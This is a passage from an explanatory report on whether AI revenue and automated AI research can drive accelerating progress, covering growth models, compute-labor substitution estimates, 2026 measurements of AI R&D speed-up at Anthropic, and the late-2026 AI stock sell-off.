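Better models bring in revenue, which pays for bigger training runs in the training compute loop and for more experiments and more AI researchers in the research compute loop.

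Existing figures give a rough idea of the missing terms. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year for AI developers, and the best models gain about 14 points a year. If better models caused all of this growth, the revenue response would be ln(3) / 14, or about 0.078 per point, and

training compute loop = 0.078 × 6.5 ≈ 0.51

This number plays the same part as β in the two-equation model, since it measures how strongly revenue responds to effective compute. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, in line with an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, then

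research compute loop = 0.51 × 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.34

The three terms, 0.56, 0.51 and 0.34, add up to about 1.4. Two loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration could therefore sustain one together.

The total is probably too high, because the calculation wrongly credits capability with sales growth that came from more people learning to use AI. If the research loop's strength is 0.56, the total still exceeds 1 if better models alone raise revenue by at least 76 percent a year. If the strength is 0.28, they would have to raise revenue 2.5-fold a year. The formula also assumes that a developer with twice the revenue can buy twice as many chips without pushing up their price, which was clearly untrue of memory in 2026. A total above 1 indicates only that progress would accelerate, not how quickly. The two revenue terms take effect more slowly because new data centers have to be built first.

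The loops may also depend on each other more than these sums suggest. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues finds that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an appendix, they illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (algorithms or compute, whichever is smaller) × compute

If algorithm quality and compute both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling algorithm quality alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 40,000. Automated research would then stall soon after investment did. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers developed algorithms for large runs because compute kept growing. If compute were fixed, AI researchers might instead look for algorithms that work well on small runs.

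### Why the models disagree

| Model | What sets spending on compute | How AI enters research | Parameters that matter most | Tests of either loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Fixed growth rates after the "wake up" point, plus growth in world output | Automates software and hardware research | Compute needed for full automation; size of the 10,000-fold gap | Takeoff lasts 12 years without AI automation, 5 with it |
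| Korinek and Suh | Households' saving sets capital; AI's progress is fixed | Only in an extension | Distribution of task complexity | Without new capital, gains from AI stop early but AI isn't delayed |
| AI Futures Project | Growth in compute is an input | Automates coding, then research taste | Growth of the time horizon; improvement of research taste | Lower estimates of early research gains helped delay automated coding by 3–5 years |
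| Cunningham and colleagues | Fixed in the calculation; revenue pays for compute in the theory | Raises research effort | Research gain per index point; return to research | With compute fixed, the research loop's strength is 0.56 |
| GATE | A planner maximizes the value of future consumption | Not directly; richer economies spend more on research | Compute needed for full automation; FLOP gap; returns to research | No run includes automated research |

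Part of the disagreement comes from how the models are built. GATE and Davidson's model use similar figures for the compute that full automation needs, about 10^36.5 and 10^36 operations, though each figure is based on software from a different year. Both models also assume that companies adopt AI immediately. Yet the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027 in GATE's default run, while Davidson's median results don't reach that pace until a few years before 2043. Investment is probably the biggest reason for the difference. GATE's planner puts about a quarter of world output into AI in the first year, whereas spending on compute in Davidson's model takes about three years to double.

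The models also automate different things. In a review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would greatly raise growth by itself, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up the rise in growth but might not cause it alone. Korinek and Suh's main model and GATE both automate production, so they can produce very fast growth without a research loop. The AI Futures Project and Cunningham and colleagues focus on AI's capabilities, which could advance quickly while the wider economy changed little.

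Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI might become much better at tasks that are easy to check, including improving algorithms, without becoming much better at the work most customers pay for. The research loop could then accelerate while revenue lagged. In that case the sum of 1.4 would be too high, because it depends on the same capability driving both.

Some results seem to conflict because they start from different conditions. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which output grows without limit within six years. The simulation includes both loops and assumes that AI has fully automated software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research. Both results could be right, since a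 loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

People who use the same model can disagree more about the future than people who use different models, because they choose different parameter values. Changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model moves the date of automated coding by 21 years, and lowering the training requirement in Davidson's model moves his date for full automation by almost ten years. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, found its results confusing and thought this might be mainly because its settings were so far from what he considers likely.

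AI developers could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how quickly algorithms improve inside the companies and how the companies split research spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers. They also want direct measures of how much AI contributes to research, such as its share of technical advances. For the revenue loop, they ask for evidence on how a developer's cost of raising money changes when its models improve.

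## Is broad deployment or automated AI research the stronger engine?

If AI systems can keep improving algorithms on the chips a developer already has, the research loop could move much faster than the revenue loop. If they need more and more compute for experiments, research can speed up only as fast as customers and investors pay for chips. Estimates from 2025 support both possibilities, and work published in 2026 hasn't settled which is right.

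### The case for broad deployment

In their 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett begin by arguing that research contributed little to past growth. American labor productivity rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, research by private firms contributed 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research. Together, these account for about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

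They estimate that output responds about five times as strongly to labor as to research. With an exponent of 0.6 for labor and 0.12 for research, doubling all the labor in the economy raises output by 52 percent, while doubling research raises it by 9 percent. Companies also have less reason to buy AI researchers than other AI workers, because most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that paid for it.

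The same figures can also support the opposite conclusion. The United States spends only a twentieth as much on research labor as on labor in general, so doubling research labor would take far fewer AI workers than doubling all labor. If research needed only researchers, each AI worker would add more than three times as much output in research as elsewhere, but research also needs laboratories and equipment. Erdil and Barnett make a stronger case about where developers can earn money, which is what matters for the revenue loop.

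National growth figures are also a poor guide to what drives AI progress, because a few thousand AI researchers could set its pace while barely affecting the figures. Erdil and Barnett therefore argue separately that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Among the kinds of software they compare, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in compute for experiments, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they admit it doesn't establish whether clever researchers could manage with fewer. They also point out that software libraries and coding assistants have already automated much of the programming in research without causing explosive progress.

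Their remaining argument is that research takes a wide range of skills. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that only six, such as writing articles or grant applications, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do most ordinary jobs.

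This argument works well for medicine but less well for AI research, most of which happens on computers. Supporters of the research loop don't need AI to automate all of science first. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a popular version of the supporters' claim, in which robotics may take longer but automated AI engineers then solve the remaining problems. Still, AI research involves more than coding, including planning long projects and judging which ideas are worth testing.

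The summary of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with Erdil and Besiroglu, describes both men as doubtful about an intelligence explosion but convinced that the economy will eventually double every year or two. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad deployment.

### The case for automated research

Better algorithms run on existing chips, so the research loop can continue during the two years or so it takes to build a gigawatt data center. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, a developer could train a dozen models in the time it takes to build one such data center. Developers can work on several models at once, so not every model builds on the one before it, but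 each can help with the research behind later ones.

The loop needs more than speed to sustain itself, because improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome this. The usual test is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it doubles 1.2 times, software becomes 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2), so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. That is more than enough for the next doubling of research effort, and progress accelerates. If it doubles only 0.83 times, the same chips can run 1.8 times as many researchers, and progress slows.

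The published figures fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. His own is 1.07. He divides the growth of AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold:

ln(2.5) / ln(2.4) ≈ 1.07

(The result uses unrounded growth rates.) Compute for experiments also grew over this period, so an estimate that counts only staff may credit researchers with progress that came from the extra compute. If total research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be about 0.84 and the loop would fall short.

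Tadepalli's second condition is that AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't hold back overall progress. This condition looks easier to meet than the first. When he varies the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations leave out superhuman research taste, which would help the loop, and the need for compute to run experiments, which could stop it.

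How fast could the loop run if it worked? Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, think that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60 percent chance of squeezing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of squeezing in more than ten years at about 20 percent. These are years of total progress, from chips and software together, which software alone would have to deliver. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, three years of progress is a factor of

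(4 × 3)^3 = 1,728

Software would have to become about 1,700 times as efficient in a year, when it normally takes almost seven years to improve that much.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made the best-known forecast of this kind. In his 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, written with several colleagues, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence in 2027. His group's newer model gives later dates.

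### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson accepts that a lack of compute could stop a software-only explosion, and calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea. A million AI researchers might have excellent ideas but no spare chips to test them on. But they might also choose experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what would otherwise take large ones.

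Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. A developer would then use 41 percent more compute per researcher if σ is 0.5 (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41), or six times as much if σ is 2.58.

The same number determines how much a developer gains from extra researchers when its compute stays fixed. A standard formula is

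research effort = (w × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × labor^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where w is the weight on compute. Start with one unit of each input and set w to 0.5. If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, so a hundredfold increase in labor gives

1 / (0.5 / 1 + 0.5 / 100) ≈ 1.98

Research effort doesn't even double. Here are the results for other values:

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
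|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are. There is no such limit if the elasticity is above 1, because AI researchers can then substitute for compute.

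Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on pay, staff numbers, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They then checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay. Their main estimate is 2.58, which means AI researchers are a very good substitute for compute.

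Their other estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. The only change from the first version is the assumption that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest runs grow a hundredfold, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Companies bought far more compute per researcher over this period. In the first version, they did so because compute had become cheaper, whereas in the second they needed near-frontier experiments even though these had become more expensive.

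The data aren't good enough to show which engine is stronger. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They took that ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a contrary estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant. But if it changed much, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong, and the one near zero could be badly wrong because it treats the number of possible experiments as constant.

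Erdil and Barnett base their guess on American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and equipment is about 0.7. They say a value this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In the table above, an elasticity of 0.7 caps research effort at five times its starting level. Even if progress rose in proportion to effort, that would fall short of the nearly sevenfold speed-up in software needed to fit three years of progress into one. A fivefold increase would still be a dramatic change for a developer whose rivals hadn't automated their research.

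The limit also depends heavily on w, the weight on compute. Suppose σ is 0.7. If w is two-thirds, leaving researchers' pay a third of the weight, in line with its share of development costs, unlimited labor raises research effort only 2.6-fold. If w is one-fifth, the limit is 43-fold. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration from labor alone, but research effort could still rise a lot before reaching the limit.

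A better test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute and measure their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, and suggest replacing human labor with AI labor to make it cheaper. They also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. In their September 2026 paper, they considered the evidence inconclusive.

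### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Even if researchers could manage without more experiments, their discoveries might be worth less on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a run of 10^20 operations, and this factor doubles with every hundredfold increase in the size of the run. In a run of 10^24 operations, the method cuts compute by a factor of 40. Measured efficiency has quadrupled because more chips allowed a larger run, although nobody has improved the method.

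Much past progress seems to have depended on scale in this way. In a 2025 study that Tadepalli describes, Gundlach and colleagues trained older types of model with and without particular innovations and estimated how much computing power the innovations would save at the scale of today's largest training runs. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale supplied a factor of 2,700, and everything else supplied only about 2.6, or about 9 percent a year. If that were the right rate for Tadepalli's calculation, his return of 1.07 would fall to 0.1.

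The 9 percent figure is probably not the right rate, because it describes training, while the research loop needs AI researchers that are cheap to run. Tadepalli prefers evidence from the falling price of getting a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. With the effect of better chips removed, the compute required fell about 3.2-fold a year, though the plausible range is wide (1.5 to 6.8) and the estimate covers a short period and few models. A halt in compute growth also wouldn't undo the gains already available at today's scale.

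Cunningham and colleagues report a less extreme version of the result, in which training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to nearly 8-fold and almost 100-fold. A researcher who tests an idea only in small runs may therefore miss most of its value, which gives some support to Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments.

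Another estimate, by Whitfill and others, attributes 46 percent of the growth in AI's time horizon to better algorithms and the rest to compute. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. With algorithms alone, it would still double about every 285 days. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without the extra compute, which is in doubt.

Gains may also come in bursts. AI is most useful for improving software when it can easily check the result, for example by timing a program. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute as before, so it is 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further improvements to that step can't make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally unless the other step also improves. Cunningham and colleagues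 call such a burst a growth spurt. At first, it would look much like the start of a self-sustaining loop, so a year of impressive acceleration could be either.

### What developers measured in 2026

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's researchers divided the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far Claude had automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Tadepalli notes that outsiders can't check the ratings because the company published only totals. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings.

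Claude's share of tasks doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did 26 percent of the work and staff spread themselves over the rest, each remaining task would get about 1.35 times as much attention (1 / 0.74). That fits Anthropic's statement in the same period that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. Other internal measures rose much faster. For example, the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day grew roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but nobody would expect progress to grow by the same factor. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it hasn't reached full self-improvement, and that the trend would lead there only "given enough compute".

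OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By its definition, this is a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurement, and more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

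The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If so, Anthropic's pace would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI multiplied it by a further 1.6.

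This is better evidence than the developers' own figures, but it is still uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Some of the speed-up also has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025.

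Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report.

Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model report a much larger gain in their own work, saying on average that it makes them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate for the whole company, a 1.6-fold gain in pace would suggest that something other than labor was holding research back. In the earlier table, ten times the labor raises research effort only 1.8-fold when the elasticity is 0.5. But the comparison doesn't establish a bottleneck, because people tend to overestimate such gains, only some employees use that model, and a new tool takes months to affect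 finished models.

METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research. By his account, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

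### How each loop helps the other

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the acceleration may still depend on the revenue loop. Anthropic's spending on training, research and its own use of Claude rose about fivefold in a year. That money paid for experiments and for the chips that run Claude as a research assistant. A company with the same models and far fewer chips would presumably have gained less.

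The earlier formula shows how much the loops could matter to each other. Suppose σ is 0.7, both inputs have equal weight, and a developer quadruples its compute:

| Labor available | Research effort before | Research effort after | Gain from the extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting amount | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8-fold |
| 100 times as much | 3.7 | 11.9 | 3.2-fold |

Compute is worth more to a developer with plenty of AI researchers, because those researchers have more good ideas that need chips to test. In this case, automated research makes the revenue loop more valuable instead of replacing it. If σ is 2.58, however, the same purchase raises research effort by only about 13 percent when labor is abundant. The research loop would then hardly depend on new chips, and a developer could speed up its research even if its sales stalled.

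The two loops overlap most in coding. A developer can sell other firms access to a model that writes good software and also use it to help run experiments. Erdil and Barnett advised developers to concentrate on ordinary office work, such as operating commercial software, because it would be more profitable than building brilliant research assistants. Coding has let developers do some of both. Sales of coding tools pay for research compute, and customers' complaints show where the model fails.

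However, the benefits don't arrive at the same time. The models that sped up Anthropic's research in 2026 were largely unreleased, so they were helping its staff before they earned anything from customers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect, so visible progress in research can bring in investment before it brings in sales.

The distinction between the loops becomes less clear over longer periods. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates AI's effect on software from its effects on chip design and chip production. AI that designs better chips is doing research, but the developer benefits only after a factory has made them. AI that helps produce more chips has to work in factories, power plants and mines as well as in offices. Erdil and Barnett similarly argue that AI could help escape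 a compute bottleneck by speeding up the supply of chips, but only if companies throughout the supply chain, and probably well beyond it, were already using it.

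## What could slow or reverse the loop?

In the two-equation model of the loop, a developer earns revenue R = aC^β from its compute C and buys p(sR + F) of new compute each year. The loop slows only if one of these terms falls or companies retire chips sooner. In late 2026, investors, voters and developers were putting downward pressure on these terms.

### The size of the world economy

World output limits sR + F, because the money for chips has to come out of what the world produces. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026. That is about 0.6 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

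The 2026 plans are about 77 percent above 2025 spending. If capex keeps growing at that rate and the world economy grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation, then

share of GWP after t years = 0.61% × (1.77 / 1.05)^t

The share reaches 10 percent after 5.4 years, so 2032 would be the first full year above that level. The date depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of capex | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10% of GWP |
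|---|---|---|
| 84% | Third quarter of 2026 against a year earlier | 5.0 |
| 77% | 2026 plans against 2025 | 5.4 |
| 37% | Capex of $1 trillion in 2027 | 10.5 |
| 28% | Capex of $935 billion in 2027 | 14 |

Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The Indian broker JM Financial has a lower forecast, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*.

The industry doesn't seem to be planning for 77 percent growth either. In *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*, Weinberg reports that Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares Management, says companies plan to spend about $5 trillion on AI infrastructure between now and 2030. At 77 percent growth, the four hyperscalers alone would spend almost $15 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

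The 10 percent threshold is arbitrary, but by then the hyperscalers would be using more than a third of the world's savings. At the same growth rate, they would need all of those savings about two years later. Long before that, they would have to outbid everyone who wants money to build houses, factories and roads.

Once the share stops rising, capex can grow only as fast as the economy. With growth of 3 percent a year after inflation, and data centers that deliver 39 percent more compute per dollar each year, the amount of compute that companies buy would grow by a factor of

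1.03 × 1.39 ≈ 1.43

a year, compared with about 2.4 at the 2026 pace of spending.

AI could raise the ceiling by making the economy grow faster. If world output grew by 20 percent a year, the factor would be 1.67 even with a constant share. In GATE, growth passes that rate when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less growth. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites his estimate that AI will raise output by a total of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. If that held worldwide, AI would add at most about $1.9 trillion to annual output, and customers as a group would have no reason to pay more than that for AI each year. Capex growing by 77 percent a year would pass $1.9 trillion in 2028. Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since, so it may well be too low. Still, the ceiling could be much lower than 10 percent of GWP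 if AI is less useful than its developers expect.

The hyperscalers' own cash already limits their investment more tightly than world output does. The four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow in the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Further growth in their investment therefore depends on faster sales growth or outside funding.

### Price competition

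Price competition lowers *a*, the revenue that a given amount of compute brings in. The price of an AI capability falls quickly once it is no longer new. Text from a model about as capable as GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, once cost about $20 per million tokens, and Dubach puts the price in early 2026 at about 7 cents. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a median of 50-fold a year, and faster since January 2024.

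Developers avoid most of this fall by selling newer models, which is why most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its latest ones. But they can charge a high price for a new model only until someone else offers a similar one for less. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average.

A short lead over rivals makes it hard to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after the cost of serving customers, until a cheap rival appears. The developer needs six months to recover the development cost. If the rival appears after three, the developer is $3 billion short and still has to pay for the next model.

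AI shares fell in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a lower-cost model, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics argues that Anthropic's accounts show weakening pricing power, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street asks what can save AI trade after Anthropic wipeout*. She thinks the leading developers have trouble getting customers to pay enough to justify the developers' spending.

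The investor Dan Niles makes a similar case in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026). He says the combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic slowed from 75 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 48 percent in the third, while their combined losses rose from $7.9 billion to about $8.4 billion. He blames a price war.

His figures are less alarming in dollars. The two companies had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, which implies about $18.2 billion in the second and $10.4 billion in the first. They added $7.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $8.8 billion in the third. Their losses fell from about 43 cents to 31 cents per dollar of sales. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by only about 3 percent. A price war may be starting, but so far it has cost Anthropic much less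 than renting expensive compute at short notice.

The usual reply to worries about prices is that cheaper AI gets used more. Whether that rescues the loop depends on why the price fell. Take a data center that runs at full capacity and serves 100 jobs a day at $1 each:

| | Jobs the same chips can serve | Price per job | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | $1.00 | $100 |
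| Better software halves the compute per job, and the price halves | 200 | $0.50 | $100 |
| A rival forces the price down by half | 100 | $0.50 | $50 |

With better software, the developer loses nothing if demand doubles and gains if it more than doubles. When a rival forces the price down, extra demand doesn't help because the chips are already busy, so the developer has to buy a second set to get back to $100.

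Both kinds of price cut are happening at once. According to Fitzgerald, Meta expects to cut the cost of running Muse, its AI assistant, by more than 90% within a year, and such savings leave room for lower prices. But developers also pass savings on because their rivals do, which leaves them with less money for training.

In the long-run formula for the loop, compute growth settles at 60 percent a year if chips improve by 20 percent a year, *a* grows by 10 percent a year and β is 0.5. If falling prices caused *a* to shrink by 10 percent a year instead, compute would still grow, but only by 20 percent a year, a third as fast.

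If customers switch to open models, cloud companies would be hurt later than AI developers. A customer who switches from Claude to an open model still pays for chips to run it, but no longer pays the margin that funds training. Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* points out that if more customers switch, Anthropic and OpenAI might invest less in compute. That would hurt cloud companies, because those two developers account for much of the capacity that customers have ordered years ahead.

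### A loss of investor confidence

Investors can cut F much faster than customers can change what they spend on AI. Autumn 2026 was the first serious test of how much this matters.

The technology-heavy US Nasdaq stock index reached a record on October 6. By November 20, it had fallen 17.9 percent and Nvidia had fallen 47.5 percent (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Five days later, Anthropic's shares touched $73.85, 11 percent below the price the company had sold them for the week before (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*).

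According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, doubts about AI spending only partly caused the fall in AI stocks. The yield on ten-year US government debt also reached 5.04 percent, and higher yields make future profits worth less today. Nvidia's chief executive resigned and then returned. Voters backed limits on data centers in the midterm elections, and the Nasdaq then entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak.

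JM Financial describes the sell-off as a repricing of borrowing costs, political permission to build and the quality of the financing, which seems right. Weak sales were not a cause, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion and analysts were still raising their profit forecasts. The fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence that customers want less AI.

Borrowing became much harder for the weakest companies. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 percent. Investors who want a 10 percent return would pay $31.3 billion for the data center in the earlier example, which earns nothing for two years and then $10 billion a year for five. At 18 percent they would pay only $22.5 billion, so a builder that depends on such investors would have to spend 28 percent less, even though the data center would earn the same amount.

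CoreWeave has found a way around this for now. It said it won't sell ordinary bonds at current prices and will borrow against its customers' contracts instead. At the end of November, its banks began selling a loan backed by a contract with Meta. Investing News Network reports that the loan should get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's own debt. Lenders evidently still trusted Meta to pay its bills but doubted that CoreWeave could survive without such a customer.

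The larger companies also pay more to borrow. In late November, the price of insurance against a default by Oracle, Alphabet or SpaceX reached a record high for each company. Oracle has the least room to borrow because S&P Global had already cut its credit rating to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

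The sell-off had mixed effects on plans to raise money by selling shares:

| Company | Plan or expectation | Outcome by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion | $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, with up to $20 billion expected in total |
| Anthropic | A valuation of up to $2 trillion | $119.5 billion, including sales by its founders, at about $1.5 trillion |
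| Meta | $97.5 billion | $37.5 billion sold, and a further $60 billion delayed |

The figures for OpenAI come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the original target valuation at $1.5 trillion. The lower valuation alone costs OpenAI little, since raising $30 billion would mean selling 2.3 percent of the company instead of 2.1 percent. The missing $10 billion or more matters far more because it equals at least a fifth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026.

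Anthropic's public share sale grew to $93.5 billion because the banks used their option to sell extra shares, according to Business Today's *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO*. Investors were therefore still willing to put record sums into one developer while becoming more careful with its main rival.

Meta's delay comes instead from a shareholder lawsuit. The company agreed not to issue a new class of shares while it fights the suit, and the $60 billion program can't start without those shares. The trial begins in April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

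Nvidia helps support weaker borrowers. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data center leases and agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. These promises reassure lenders in normal times, but in a serious slump Nvidia would have to honor them while its own chip sales were falling.

The largest buyers are less exposed to this threat because they need outside investors for only a small part of their spending. Without borrowing or drawing on savings, the four biggest hyperscalers would have had to cut their third-quarter capex by about 15 percent. That would have hurt chip makers, but spending would still have been more than 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

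For the stock of compute to shrink, spending would have to fall much further. Suppose companies buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and retire 20 percent of their stock annually. For every 100 units they buy this year, they own about 147 in total and will retire about 29 next year. They could therefore cut next year's purchases by 70 percent and still keep their stock constant, so a loss of confidence can slow the loop sharply without reversing it.

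By late November the sell-off hadn't visibly reduced any company's capex. Alphabet and Amazon still planned to spend more in 2027, and the S&P 500 then had its best week since April 2025. But the companies gave their latest guidance in October, before the worst of the sell-off. Their next forecasts are due in late January 2027.

### Building too much

If companies build more than customers will pay for, the extra chips bring in little revenue and β falls toward zero. When investors notice, F falls too. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the US telecom boom of the late 1990s both ended this way.

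| | British railways | US telecom | Hyperscalers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | About 7% of British output in 1847 | A little over 1% of US output in 2000 | About 2.3% of US output |
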